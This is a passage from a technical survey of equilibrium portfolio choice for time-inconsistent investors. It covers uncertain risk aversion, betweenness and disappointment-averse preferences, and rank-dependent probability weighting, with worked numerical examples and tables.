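| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Effective risk aversion is lower than E[R] by about half of Λ(t) times the squared ratio of R's standard deviation to its mean. This approximation is exact when R has a gamma distribution, of which the exponential is a special case. Over twenty years Λ is 1.8, so the reduction is about 0.9 times the squared ratio. The ratio is ½ when R is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and 1 when R is exponential. The effect on the portfolio is therefore small unless R's standard deviation is about as large as its mean.

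The effect on welfare is even smaller. If risk aversion is equally likely to be 2 or 6, an investor who ignores this uncertainty and follows Merton's rule at γ = 4 gets 126.0 by her own criterion, compared with 126.1 in equilibrium. In the exponential case the figures are 128.0 and 129.0. The share declines over time, as it does in most retirement funds, but only from 40% to 37.5% over twenty years, which is far less than is usual for such funds.

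### How low R might be

At very long horizons, the lowest possible value of R determines the exposure, because its certainty equivalent eventually far exceeds all the others. Cheng and colleagues prove that the exposure always lies between λ/E[R] and λ/r₀, where r₀ is the lowest value that R can take. The exposure approaches λ/E[R] when few investment opportunities remain, and λ/r₀ as opportunities grow towards the maximum compatible with an equilibrium. For the investor whose R is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the share would rise from 37.5% towards 75% as the horizon lengthened, but it would reach 57% only at a horizon of about a century.

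If r₀ is positive, a deterministic equilibrium exists at every horizon. The exponential distribution, however, allows values of R arbitrarily close to zero, at which an investor wants to borrow almost without limit. Under this distribution, effective risk aversion is 4 − Λ/2, which reaches zero when Λ = 8. In the example market, this occurs with about 89 years to go, and no deterministic equilibrium exists for longer horizons. If the market price of risk were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the limit would be 32 years, which is shorter than many people's working lives.

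Desmettre and Steffensen reduced the case of two possible values to a system of three differential equations, but did not show that it has a solution. Liang and colleagues showed this using the integral equation, and corrected misprints in the original formulas. Their theorem requires R to have a finite variance and h to be bounded, as it is when r₀ is positive, so it does not cover the exponential case. Cheng and colleagues assume only that E[R] is finite, and show that there is at most one deterministic equilibrium.

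### Dollars or growth rates

The share declines only because the investor averages the certainty equivalents in dollars. If she averages their logarithms instead (that is, takes their geometric mean), each logarithm is y − Rv/2 per dollar and the average is y − E[R]v/2. Her effective risk aversion is then E[R] at every date, and she follows Merton's rule with E[R] in place of γ. In *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025) find a rule of the same form, with the expected risk aversion at T, when risk aversion drifts over time and its shocks are unrelated to those of the stock.

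Balter and Schweizer say that the logarithm also makes preferences time-consistent, which is true if one compares only shares fixed in advance. But an investor who can also adjust her share as prices change would still benefit from planning to hold more stock after gains, because an average of logarithms of certainty equivalents is not linear in probabilities either.

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives a more formal reason to take the choice of average seriously. It proves that weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents are the only ways to value gambles that meet two requirements. A gamble with better chances of exceeding every level must never have a lower value, and the value of two independent gambles together must equal the sum of their separate values. For gambles in dollars, this is a strong argument for Desmettre and Steffensen's procedure.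 In that setting, however, the procedure gives the same portfolio as using expected absolute risk aversion, because the CARA certainty equivalent of normally distributed wealth is linear in absolute risk aversion. Desmettre and Steffensen confirm this for the equilibrium.

Investment returns compound, however, and the natural counterpart of adding independent gambles is multiplying independent growth factors. Applied to the logarithm of wealth growth, the theorem of Mu and colleagues singles out geometric averages of CRRA certainty equivalents. The arithmetic average fails this multiplicative version of the test. For the investor whose risk aversion R is equally likely to be 2 or 6, a decade with 37.5% in stock turns 100 into a prospect worth 112.1. If these values compounded, two such decades would be worth 125.6, but she values them at 126.0. The excess arises because R is the same in both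 decades, so a low R raises the value of both.

Some averages are more cautious than the geometric mean. Balter and Schweizer let their planner apply a concave function to the certainty equivalents, which expresses a dislike of inequality between people or, for a single investor, between the possible values of R. As this function becomes more concave, the decision approaches the one the most risk-averse type would make. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the certainty equivalents, is a moderate example. If R is equally likely to be 2 or 6, it gives an effective risk aversion of 4 + 2 tanh v. The share with twenty years to go is 35.6% instead of 39.9%, and it rises towards 37.5% as the horizon approaches. Uncertainty about R can therefore make the investor bolder or more cautious, or leave her portfolio unchanged, depending on how she averages. Since the geometric mean has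 better formal support for proportional growth, Merton's rule with γ = E[R] is a sensible default.

### When expected risk aversion is infinite

Some distributions of R put so much probability on very high values that E[R] is infinite. In this case, Cheng and colleagues found that either there are infinitely many deterministic equilibria or the only one is to hold no stock.

Holding no stock is always an equilibrium when E[R] is infinite. Suppose all later selves hold no stock. A self who holds some stock for a short time ε adds a reward proportional to ε and a variance proportional to ε. When E[R] is finite, the penalty for a small variance v is about E[R]v/2. When E[R] is infinite, the penalty is much larger than any fixed multiple of v as v shrinks. So for any nonzero holding, however small, the penalty exceeds the reward when ε is short enough, and the current self also prefers to hold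 no stock.

If later selves do take risk, the current self faces some unavoidable variance v. For very high values of R, this variance already brings the certainty equivalent close to zero, so more risk can hardly reduce it further. These values therefore lose their influence, and effective risk aversion becomes finite. Each self is then willing to invest because later selves will invest too.

For this to produce an actual strategy, the variance must be able to leave zero. An infinite E[R] means that h(0) = 0, so one solution of the backward equation for v is v = 0 throughout. Whether there are others depends on how fast h falls to zero as v does, or more exactly on whether the integral of 1/h² from zero to a small positive v is finite. If it is finite, a solution can stay at zero for as long as one likes, moving back from T, and then leave it. If it is infinite, the variance never gets away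 from zero. (The general uniqueness theorem for the integral equation doesn't apply, because h is too steep at zero.)

Cheng and colleagues illustrate both cases with a family of heavy-tailed distributions called one-sided stable laws. The member with E[e^(−Ru)] = exp(−(4u)^(3/4)) gives particularly simple numbers in the example market. Under this distribution R exceeds 100 with a probability of about 2.6%. The investor can choose any date T₀ up to T, hold no stock after it, and before it hold a share of

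5% × √(years left until T₀).

Each of these strategies is an equilibrium. If T₀ = T, she begins with 22.4% in stock, and an initial 100 is worth 109.4 to her. If T₀ is ten years before T, she begins with 15.8% in stock, and the initial 100 is worth 103.2. If she never invests, it is worth 100. With an exponent of ½ or less instead of ¾, the tail is so heavy that never investing is the only one of these strategies that is still an equilibrium.

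Cheng and colleagues propose that the investor choose, from these many equilibria, the one with the highest value at date 0, which they call the optimal equilibrium. In any of these equilibria the certainty equivalent is current wealth times e^(y/2), so a larger remaining reward is always better, and the investor does best to invest for as long as the market rewards risk. An optimal equilibrium exists only if the horizon is short enough that the exposure stays finite, but if it exists, it is unique.

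The equilibrium that is best for today's self is also at least as good as every other equilibrium at every later date and level of wealth. Each self is strictly better off with it as long as investment opportunities remain up to T. Choosing it therefore doesn't require favouring today's self over later ones, which would be questionable. But no self can bring it about alone, because if she expects her successors to stay out of the market, she should stay out as well.

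A second argument leads to the same equilibrium. Suppose the investor rules out all values of R above some very high bound, such as a million. E[R] is then finite and there is only one equilibrium. As the bound rises, this equilibrium approaches the optimal one, if the optimal one exists. An investor who is reluctant to take an infinite E[R] literally therefore doesn't have to choose between equilibria, and she holds nearly the same portfolio as someone who follows the proposal of Cheng and colleagues.

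### More risk aversion without less investment

An investor whose R tends to be higher than another's does not necessarily hold less stock, even if "tends to be higher" means first-order stochastic dominance, the usual definition. Under this definition, for every number x, her R is at least as likely as the other's to reach x. Cheng and colleagues give a counterexample that compares two investors in a market with λ = 0.4 and a horizon of twenty years.

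- Investor 1 has R = 1 with probability 90% and R = 3 with probability 10%.
- Investor 2 has R = 1 with probability 90% and R = 2 with probability 10%.

Investor 1's R dominates investor 2's, and near the terminal date she is more cautious, with an effective risk aversion of 1.2 against 1.1. With more than about twelve years left, the order reverses. With twenty years left, her effective risk aversion is 1.014 and investor 2's is 1.026, so investor 1 takes slightly more risk.

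The weights e^(−Rv/2) explain the reversal. Over a long horizon, the certainty equivalent for R = 3 becomes so small that R = 3 hardly affects the decision, and investor 1 acts almost as if R were certainly 1. The value R = 2 continues to matter for longer. The difference at twenty years is negligible in practice, but Cheng and colleagues prove that the reversal occurs whenever both investors share the same lowest positive value of R, each has it with a probability strictly between zero and one, the next possible value is higher for investor 1, and the horizon offers enough investment opportunities.

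A stronger ordering, the reverse hazard rate order, does guarantee the expected result. Let F₁ and F₂ be the cumulative distribution functions of the two investors' R, so that F₁(x) is the probability that investor 1's R is at most x. R₁ dominates R₂ in this order if the ratio F₂(x)/F₁(x) never increases as x rises. If R₁ dominates R₂, both means are finite, and investor 2 has an equilibrium for the given horizon, then investor 1's exposure is never higher than investor 2's. If the two distributions also differ, investor 1's exposure is strictly lower at every date when λ is not zero. The result extends to infinite means if both investors follow their optimal equilibria.

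The condition requires that R₁ still tend to be higher than R₂ after one learns that both lie below some bound, whatever the bound is. This requirement is appropriate because a long horizon gradually removes the influence of high values. The counterexample violates it because, given that R is at most 2, investor 1's R must be 1, while investor 2's may still be 2. The ratio F₂/F₁ therefore equals 1 between 1 and 2, rises to 1.11 between 2 and 3, and then returns to 1. If both investors instead had the same possible values, 1 and 3, and investor 1 merely had a higher probability of 3, the ratio would only fall, and she would take less risk at every date.

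Cheng and colleagues also consider an adviser who sets R to the mean of n independent estimates from the same distribution. The equilibrium exposure falls as n grows and approaches Merton's λ/E[R]. For exponential estimates with a mean of 4, the share with twenty years to go is 48.4% with one estimate, 39.7% with the mean of four and 38.4% with the mean of ten.

The effect of averaging across different people is less predictable. In another of their examples, λ is 0.5 and the horizon is fifty years. One person's R is 0.1 with probability 20% and 8 with probability 80%, and another's is certainly 1.5. A joint investor whose R is halfway between theirs takes more risk than either when the horizon is long. With fifty years to go, her effective risk aversion is about 1.1, against 2.4 for the first person and 1.5 for the second. The first person might be almost indifferent to risk, but the value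 R = 8 still strongly influences her at this horizon. The joint investor's two possible values are 0.8 and 4.75, each halfway between one of the first person's values and 1.5. Her later selves take more risk than the first person's, so her higher value loses its influence sooner.

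## Betweenness preferences and disappointment aversion

Under the betweenness preferences of Chew and Dekel, a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. An investor who is indifferent between lotteries P and Q therefore finds a coin toss between them just as good. This requirement rules out many other departures from expected utility.

### A reference point that the lottery sets itself

In *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, Liang and colleagues study the betweenness preferences that are also scale-invariant, so that doubling every outcome doubles the certainty equivalent. For risky wealth X, the certainty equivalent is the number g that solves

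E[F(X/g)] = 0,

where F is an increasing, concave function with F(1) = 0. The function F gives each outcome a score. Outcomes above g score more than zero and outcomes below it score less. The certainty equivalent is the level at which the average score is exactly zero, so the investor judges each outcome against a reference point that depends on the lottery as a whole.

For example, take

F(x) = ½(1 − x⁻¹) + ½(1 − x⁻⁵)/5,

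which mixes CRRA utility functions with risk aversions 2 and 6 in equal parts. A lottery that pays 80 or 125 with equal probability has a certainty equivalent of 93.5. Measured against that level, 80 scores −0.20 and 125 scores +0.20. With risk aversion 2 alone the certainty equivalent would be 97.6, and with 6 alone it would be 90.0.

With uncertain risk aversion, averaging utility functions gave results that depended on the currency unit. That problem does not arise here because X/g has no unit. Both component functions have value 0 and slope 1 at x = 1, so the investor in effect rescales them to agree on the value of a small gain at her certainty equivalent.

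Such a preference satisfies betweenness because, for fixed g, the average score is linear in probabilities, like expected utility. Suppose P has a higher certainty equivalent than Q. Measured against P's certainty equivalent, P scores zero on average and Q scores less than zero, so a mixture of the two scores at most zero and its certainty equivalent cannot be higher than P's. Measured against Q's certainty equivalent, the mixture scores at least zero, so its certainty equivalent cannot be lower than Q's.

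The same property explains the time inconsistency. Today's best plan maximises E[F(W(T)/g)] with g fixed at the value of that plan, so today's self behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function F(x/g). In the example, the relative risk aversion of this function is 4 when final wealth equals g, falls towards 2 at higher levels and rises towards 6 at lower ones. Today's self would therefore like later selves to hold more stock after gains. But a later self computes a new reference point g from her own prospects. After a gain, g has risen along with her wealth, so she is no more willing to take risk than before.

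### The equilibrium in closed form

A deterministic strategy makes wealth growth lognormal, so the condition on the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) applies. Liang and colleagues reached the equilibrium by another route, the stochastic maximum principle, and expressed it through two functions. The function H(v) is the certainty equivalent of the purely random part of growth. (It is not the clock function that had the same letter earlier.) With ξ a standard normal variable, it solves

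E[F(exp(√v ξ)/H(v))] = 0,

and the certainty equivalent per dollar is g = exp(y − v/2)H(v). If Z stands for growth divided by its certainty equivalent, their second function is

G(v) = E[Z F′(Z)] / E[−Z² F″(Z)].

This is the function h from the MRS condition. To check it, differentiate E[F(Z)] = 0. A rise in y scales up all outcomes and hence g in the same proportion, so g_y = g. A rise in v at a fixed y changes the expectation of any smooth function f of lognormal growth X at the rate ½E[X²f″(X)], which gives

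½E[Z²F″(Z)] − (g_v/g) E[Z F′(Z)] = 0.

Solving for g_v and substituting into h = −g_y/(2g_v) gives G. Effective risk aversion, 1/G, is therefore an average of F's relative risk aversion, −zF″(z)/F′(z), over possible outcomes, with weights proportional to zF′(z).

G depends only on v, so the clock solves the problem as before, with G in place of h. A solution always exists when F mixes CRRA utilities whose risk aversions lie between two positive bounds, because G then lies between the reciprocals of those bounds. Liang and colleagues also solve a version for dollar gains and losses, in which X − g replaces X/g. The formulas have the same form but give a dollar holding instead of a share of wealth.

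### A mixture of two utilities

For the mixture of risk aversions 2 and 6, write C₂ and C₆ for the certainty equivalents that the two CRRA utilities would give separately. The equation for g becomes

5w₂ + w₆ = 6, where w₂ = g/C₂ and w₆ = (g/C₆)⁵,

and effective risk aversion is

(2w₂ + 6w₆)/(w₂ + w₆).

When no risk remains, g, C₂ and C₆ are equal, the weights w₂ and w₆ are both 1, and effective risk aversion is 4. The more risk remains, the further g falls below C₂ and rises above C₆, so w₂ shrinks and w₆ grows. With twenty years to go in the running example (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, r = 0), w₂ is 0.89, w₆ is 1.53, and effective risk aversion is 4.52.

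Here, high values of risk aversion gain influence at long horizons, because bad outcomes become more likely and the utility function with risk aversion 6 assigns them very low utility. These values lost influence at long horizons when the investor averaged certainty equivalents. The table compares the two investors with a Merton investor whose γ is 4.

| Years to go | Merton, γ = 4 | Average of certainty equivalents, 2 and 6 | Betweenness mixture, 2 and 6 |
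|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 39.9% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

If the horizon kept lengthening, the share in the last column would approach 25%, Merton's share for γ = 6. As in the earlier examples, the difference between the equilibrium share and Merton's 37.5% matters little to the investor. By her own criterion, an initial 100 is worth 123.4 in equilibrium and 123.1 if every self holds 37.5%.

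If the mixture contains only one utility function, with risk aversion γ, the weighted average has a single term, so G = 1/γ for every v and the strategy is Merton's rule. G can also be constant in a mixture of two utility functions. For example, weighted power utility, whose equilibrium was exactly Merton's rule, mixes one CRRA utility with risk aversion below 1 and one with risk aversion above 1, in proportions that keep the two weights equal.

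### When borrowing costs more than saving earns

The original solution used open-loop strategies. Liang, Xia and Zhang (2023) prove in *Equilibrium stochastic control with implicitly defined objective functions* that this solution is also a closed-loop equilibrium, and the only one among strategies that vary continuously over time and do not depend on wealth. Their method also covers portfolio limits, with the same projection as before, and a market where the investor borrows at a higher interest rate than she earns on savings.

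With one stock, a saving rate r and a borrowing rate b, she compares two versions of Merton's formula:

- If G(μ − b)/σ² is at least 1, she borrows and holds that share.
- If G(μ − r)/σ² is at most 1, she saves and holds that share.
- Otherwise she holds exactly 100% in stock and neither borrows nor saves.

In the last case with several stocks, she acts as if she faced a single interest rate between b and r. That rate depends on her effective risk aversion, so investors with different preferences no longer all hold the same mix of stocks.

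Because effective risk aversion changes with the horizon, one investor can pass through all three cases. Suppose that, in the running example, F gives 90% weight to CRRA utility with risk aversion 1 and 10% to CRRA utility with risk aversion 3, and that loans cost 1% a year. With twenty years to go, the investor holds 95% in stock. Her stock share rises to 100% when about sixteen years remain and stays there for thirteen years. She borrows a little in the last three and a half years and ends with 104% in stock.

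If loans were free, she would hold 91% in stock with twenty years to go and 125% at the end. A higher borrowing rate therefore raises her initial share because her later selves take less risk, as happened when the wealth-scaled mean-variance investor faced a cap on stock.

### Disappointment

Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, which he proposed in 1991, is a betweenness preference in which the score has a kink at the certainty equivalent. The investor has an ordinary utility function U and subtracts a penalty for outcomes that fall short of g:

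U(g) = E[U(X)] − β E[(U(g) − U(X))₊].

The subscript + means that only positive shortfalls count. With β = 0, this is expected utility. With β = 0.5, a utility shortfall below the certainty equivalent counts 1.5 times as much as an equal utility gain above it.

Disappointment aversion can produce Allais's choices. In the version of his lotteries with a lowest prize of 5 million francs, an investor with CRRA utility and γ = 1.6 prefers B to A and D to C. If she is also averse to disappointment, with β = 0.25, she values B at 99.8 million and so prefers the sure 100 million. She still prefers D, which she values at 5.71 million, to C, which she values at 5.69 million. B has only a 1% chance of paying 5 million, but that outcome would disappoint her severely because her certainty equivalent is about 100 million. Receiving 5 million from C or D would be only a mild disappointment, since her certainty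 equivalent for each is less than 6 million.

The kink also changes her attitude to small risks. An example is a coin toss that raises or lowers the wealth of an investor with log utility by the same percentage.

| Size of the gain or loss | Cost of the risk with β = 0 | Cost of the risk with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50% | 2.48% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.20% |

Without disappointment aversion, the cost of the gamble is proportional to its variance, so making the gamble ten times smaller makes it a hundred times less costly. With disappointment aversion, the cost falls by a factor of only about twelve, because for small gambles it is nearly proportional to the standard deviation. Economists call this first-order risk aversion and the usual case second-order risk aversion. An ordinary utility function is almost a straight line over a short enough range, so an expected-utility maximiser is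 almost indifferent to very small risks. Disappointment aversion adds a kink, which does not flatten out however short the range.

### Why the investor holds no stock

With log utility, the certainty equivalent of lognormal growth has an exact formula,

g = exp(y − v/2 − k√v).

The constant k depends only on β. It is −c, where c is the negative number that solves c + β[cN(c) + n(c)] = 0, and N and n are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For β = 0.5, k is 0.162. Effective risk aversion comes out as

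2 MRS = 1 + k/√v,

which has no upper limit as v shrinks to zero. The slope g_v, which the equilibrium condition requires, does not exist at v = 0.

Suppose all later selves hold no stock, and today's self considers holding some for one trading day in the running example. A 100% share would have an expected return of 0.024% and a standard deviation of 1.26%. The disappointment penalty is 0.162 times the standard deviation, or 0.20%, which is more than eight times the expected return. A smaller share does not change this ratio, because it reduces the penalty and the expected return in the same proportion. A shorter period raises the ratio, because the expected return shrinks faster than the standard deviation.

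Liang and colleagues prove in their paper on generalised disappointment aversion that this reasoning holds for every β > 0 and every sufficiently smooth concave utility function. Holding no stock is an equilibrium, and the only deterministic one, however high the expected return.

Uniqueness needs a further argument, because the penalty for extra risk is much smaller if later selves already take some. When v is small, h is close to √v/k, so 1/h² is close to k²/v and its integral from zero is infinite. By the test used for investors with infinite expected risk aversion, the variance must then stay at zero. Each self would be willing to invest if her successors did, but the last selves have no successors whose risk could reduce their own penalty.

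Liang and colleagues say their result agrees with that of Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Jun Liu, who in 2005 used backward induction to study disappointment-averse investors over two periods. In discrete time, however, the result depends on the length of a period. In the running example, an investor with log utility who keeps her share fixed within each period stays out of the market only if β is at least the value in the table.

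| Time between decisions | Smallest β at which she holds no stock |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.12 |
| Three months | 0.46 |
| One month | 0.24 |
| One trading day | 0.05 |

In continuous time the critical value is zero. The investor with β = 0.5 would buy stock if she could decide only once a year, but she stays out of the market because she can trade more often.

Not investing leaves her much worse off by her own standards. Keeping 50% in stock for twenty years would make an initial 100 worth 153 to her, against 100 in equilibrium. Every self with more than about five months to go would rather have all selves hold 50% until the end than have none of them invest. The plan fails because the selves in the last few months would sell, which gives those just before them a reason to sell, and so on back to the start. This is a much stronger case for some form of commitment than any of the examples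 with smooth preferences.

The conclusion also fails if the investor faces another risk, even one too small to matter to most investors. Suppose that an independent lognormal shock with a standard deviation of 1%, such as an uncertain final fee, will affect her wealth at T whatever she does. The remaining variance then never reaches zero. With β = 0.5 and log utility, she holds 9% of her wealth in stock at the very end instead of none. She holds 29% with a year to go, 97% with five years to go and 129% with twenty, so she borrows to invest at the longest of these horizons. Merton's share for γ = 1 is 150%.

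In a 2024 draft, Liang and colleagues called their results a compelling explanation of the equity premium puzzle, the question of why stocks have earned so much more than safe assets if investors are only moderately risk-averse. That claim seems too strong. First-order risk aversion gives people a reason to avoid stocks that ordinary risk aversion does not. But the theorem predicts that nobody with any disappointment aversion will hold stock, whatever its expected return, and most people face risks besides stocks.

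### Moving the threshold

Bryan Routledge and Stanley Zin generalised Gul's preference in 2010 by moving the kink. Outcomes now disappoint if they fall below δ times the certainty equivalent. In the version that Liang and colleagues use, growth X over the remaining horizon has the value g that solves

U(g) = E[U(X)] − β E[(U(δg) − U(X))₊].

With δ = 0.9, an outcome has to be more than 10% below the certainty equivalent to disappoint. With δ above 1, even some outcomes above it do. In that case a sure amount is worth less than itself: with log utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1.1, a certain 100 has a value of 96.9. Liang and colleagues accept this as the mark of a person who is very easily disappointed, and prefer to speak of a "GDA value" instead of a certainty equivalent. (Routledge and Zin had rescaled the definition so that a sure 100 is worth 100, but their version works only for CRRA utility.)

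Moving the threshold away from g makes a small risk harmless again. If hardly any variance remains, growth is almost certain to end up on the same side of the threshold, where the score is smooth. At the end of the horizon the investor therefore has the same effective risk aversion as if β were zero. For log utility it is in general

2 MRS = 1 + β n(d)/[√v (1 + βN(d))],

where d measures how far the threshold lies from average log growth, in standard deviations. The factor n(d)/√v is the probability density of log growth at the threshold, so disappointment adds to risk aversion in so far as outcomes near the kink are likely. With CRRA utility and another γ, the first term becomes γ and d shifts slightly.

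For δ ≠ 1, the integral equation a(t) = h(v(t), y(t))λ(t) applies again. Liang and colleagues prove that exactly one deterministic strategy satisfies it if U is smooth and strictly concave and its relative risk aversion never falls below some positive number. Under CRRA utility, the solution can be found using the clock.

In this equilibrium the investor always holds some stock if the stock's expected excess return is positive. With CRRA utility, her share in stock is below Merton's at every date before the end. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with log utility, an expected return of 6%, an interest rate of zero, a volatility of 30% and a horizon of three years. With these values, Merton's share is 67%. Their plots use β = 0.5 and six values of δ. Solving the equation for these six values and two more gives the following shares at the start.

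| δ | Share in stock with three years to go |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 18% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 41% |
| 1.3 | 45% |

The share falls as δ rises towards 1, but beyond 1 an investor who is more easily disappointed takes more risk. If the threshold is very high, she finds almost every outcome disappointing, so the extra weight applies to nearly the whole distribution and has little effect on how she compares one outcome with another. The weight also has little effect when the threshold is so low that almost nothing disappoints her. The penalty therefore discourages risk most when the threshold lies in the middle of the likely outcomes.

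A higher β always lowers the share. With δ = 0.9 and three years to go, the share falls from 38% to 31% as β rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range that Liang and colleagues plot. An earlier version of their paper had the same pattern with γ = 2, a one-year horizon and values of β up to 4.

The horizon has a less regular effect. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the share is 67% at the end and 46% a month earlier. It is lowest, at 33%, with about nine months to go, when the threshold lies roughly one standard deviation below average log growth. The share is higher again at longer horizons, reaching 38% at three years and, if one extends the example, 53% at twenty, because the possible outcomes spread so widely that few lie near the kink.

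For most of her life, such an investor therefore behaves somewhat more cautiously than Merton's investor. An adviser who gave her Merton's share would err most when she is saving for something less than a year or two away. The difference also depends heavily on δ when δ is close to 1, where a change of one percentage point separates an investor with 18% in stock from one with none. Anyone's threshold for disappointment would be hard to measure that precisely, so a recommendation to hold no stock should not rest on an estimate that δ equals 1.

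## Probability weighting

Under disappointment aversion, an outcome's weight depends on whether it falls short of a threshold, whereas under rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, it depends on the outcome's rank among all possible outcomes. The investor has a utility function u and a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is w applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the probability of doing strictly better. The investor maximises the sum of utilities multiplied by these weights. If w(p) = p, the weights are the outcomes' probabilities, and the sum is expected utility.

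Many experiments suggest that w has an inverse-S shape, concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. Such a function is steep at both ends, so the investor exaggerates the chance of the very best and the very worst outcomes, such as winning a lottery or dying in a plane crash. A common formula comes from Tversky and Kahneman:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1−p)^δ]^(1/δ).

A smaller δ means stronger weighting, and δ = 1 means none. With δ = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) estimate for gains, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 5.5%, while a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets 8.8%. A 50% chance of the best outcome gets only 42%. This asymmetry is typical. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) reports that estimated functions tend to cross the line w(p) = p at about one third rather than one half. In continuous time, the asymmetry can determine whether an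 investor holds any stock.

Rank-dependent utility can also produce Allais's choices. In his first pair of lotteries, the risky option has a 1% chance of paying nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's function with δ = 0.61 gives that chance a weight of 8.8%, which makes the option much less attractive. In the second pair, both options probably pay nothing, and the extra 1% chance of getting nothing hardly changes the weights. With this function, an investor with CRRA utility makes both of Allais's choices if her γ lies between about 0.76 and 0.97.

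### How the weights shift as uncertainty resolves

Hu and colleagues explain the time inconsistency using the example of a stock that moves up or down ten times, with equal probability each time. At the start, the chance of ten rises is less than one in a thousand, and an investor with inverse-S weighting greatly exaggerates it. If the stock keeps rising, the chance of ten rises grows and the exaggeration shrinks. The table shows this for δ = 0.61.

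| Rises so far | Chance of ten rises | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14.6 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.3% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 20.8% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 50% | 42.1% | 0.8 |

Hu and colleagues say that no weighting is left after nine rises. But with this function, the weighting has reversed slightly by then, since the investor gives a 50% chance a weight of 42%.

A bet shows how this changes her plans. Suppose she wins 100 if the first nine moves are all up, and can then keep the prize or stake it on the tenth move, which pays 200 if it is up and nothing if it is down. Every other path pays nothing, and her utility is linear. At the start, she values staking the prize at 200 × 1.43%, or about 2.85. She values keeping it at 100 × 2.15%, or 2.15, where 2.15% is the weight she gives a 1-in-512 chance, so she plans to stake it. After nine up moves, she values staking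 at 200 × 42.1%, or about 84, so she prefers to keep the 100.

### Merton's wealth with a scaled market price of risk

Hu and colleagues were the first to find an equilibrium for such an investor in continuous time. Their market is the usual one with r = 0, and it is complete, which means that the investor can trade her way to any pattern of final wealth that she can afford. The cost of a pattern depends on the state-price density

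ρ = exp(−½∫λ² dt − ∫λ dB),

which is the price today, per unit of probability, of one dollar in a given outcome. Dollars are expensive in outcomes where the stock has done badly. An expected-utility investor buys wealth in each outcome until its marginal utility is proportional to its price, so her final wealth is

X = I(κρ),

where I is the inverse of marginal utility and the constant κ makes the plan cost exactly what she owns.

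Hu and colleagues guessed that the equilibrium with weighting has the same form, except that a factor s(t) multiplies the market price of risk. Final wealth is then I(κρ̄), where ρ̄ is the state-price density of an imaginary market in which s(t)λ(t) replaces λ(t). To test the guess, they let a self add k dollars to her stock holding for a short time ε while all later dollar holdings stay the same. To first order in ε, the change in value is quadratic in k. For the change never to be positive, the term in k must be zero and the term in k² must not be positive. The first requirement determines s, and the second holds if w is convex or inverse-S and meets the other conditions below.

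The equation for s uses the function

M(x) = E[w′(N(ξ)) e^(xξ)],

where ξ is a standard normal variable and N is its distribution function. Here ξ measures bad luck, because the slope of w near p = 1 determines the weight of the worst outcomes. M(x) is therefore an average of e^(xξ) under the weighted probabilities. Let V(t) be the integral of s²λ² from t to T. Then

s(t) = √V · M(√V)/M′(√V), V′(t) = −s(t)²λ(t)², V(T) = 0.

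Without weighting, M(x) is exp(x²/2) and s is 1, which gives the usual expected-utility solution. In general, the differential equation is singular at T because V, and possibly M′, is zero there. Hu and colleagues prove that a positive solution exists by bounding it between two straight lines near T and then extending it to date 0.

The problem has an explicit solution when w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p)/√2). This function is inverse-S and symmetric, and it gives a 1% chance of either the best or the worst outcome a weight of 5%. Here M(x) = exp(x²) and s is ½ at every date, so the investor behaves as if the stock offered only half its true reward per unit of volatility. In the example market (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, T = 20 years), an investor with exponential (CARA) utility and η = 0.04 holds $18.75 in stock, compared with $37.50 under Merton's rule.

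The factor s depends on the market and on w, but not on the utility function. It is below 1 at date t exactly when exp(−x²/2)M(x) is increasing at x = √V(t). This condition means that a little more risk hurts the investor more, in proportion, than it would without weighting. It always holds if w is strictly convex, because she then overweights bad outcomes and underweights good ones. Under inverse-S weighting, she overweights both the worst and the best outcomes, which has opposing effects on s, so whether s is below 1 depends on which effect is stronger.

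The theorem covers a narrower set of preferences than this description suggests. Utility must be defined for negative as well as positive wealth, which admits exponential utility but excludes log and power utility. The weighting function must be smooth, and its slope must not grow too fast near 0 and 1. The most restrictive condition concerns a single number,

m = −M′(0),

the average value of a standard normal shock to wealth under the weighted probabilities. Positive m means that the investor is optimistic on balance, and negative m that she is pessimistic. Hu and colleagues require that m never be positive and that near the terminal date −m(t) stay below λ√(T−t), by a fixed proportion. If w is the same at every date, only m = 0 satisfies this.

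Tversky and Kahneman's function with δ = 0.61 has m = −0.26, so it fails the test if δ is constant. Hu and colleagues therefore let δ rise to 1 at the terminal date, which makes the weighting fade out. When δ is close to 1, m is roughly proportional to −(1−δ)², so 1−δ may shrink as slowly as the fourth root of the time left. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that people's weighting changes over time. This gives some support for letting w depend on the date, but the theorem needs the weighting to disappear just before the outcome is known, and the evidence does not show that.

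### Two other routes to the equation

Liang and Yuan (2021), in *Equilibrium master equations for time-inconsistent problems with distribution dependent rewards*, derived the same differential equation from a more general theory. Each self judges a strategy by the distribution of final wealth, so Liang and Yuan track the whole distribution of wealth through time instead of a single level. Their central function, f(t, D), gives the value of final wealth if wealth at date t has the distribution D and all later selves follow the candidate strategy.

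Two conditions must hold. First, f stays constant as the distribution evolves under the candidate strategy, because the distribution of the final outcome does not change. Second, when the investor knows her current wealth, so that D puts all its probability on one number, no other action can make f rise. This second condition is the equilibrium test, and it involves only distributions without spread, but the derivative of f at those distributions also depends on its values at nearby distributions with a small spread.

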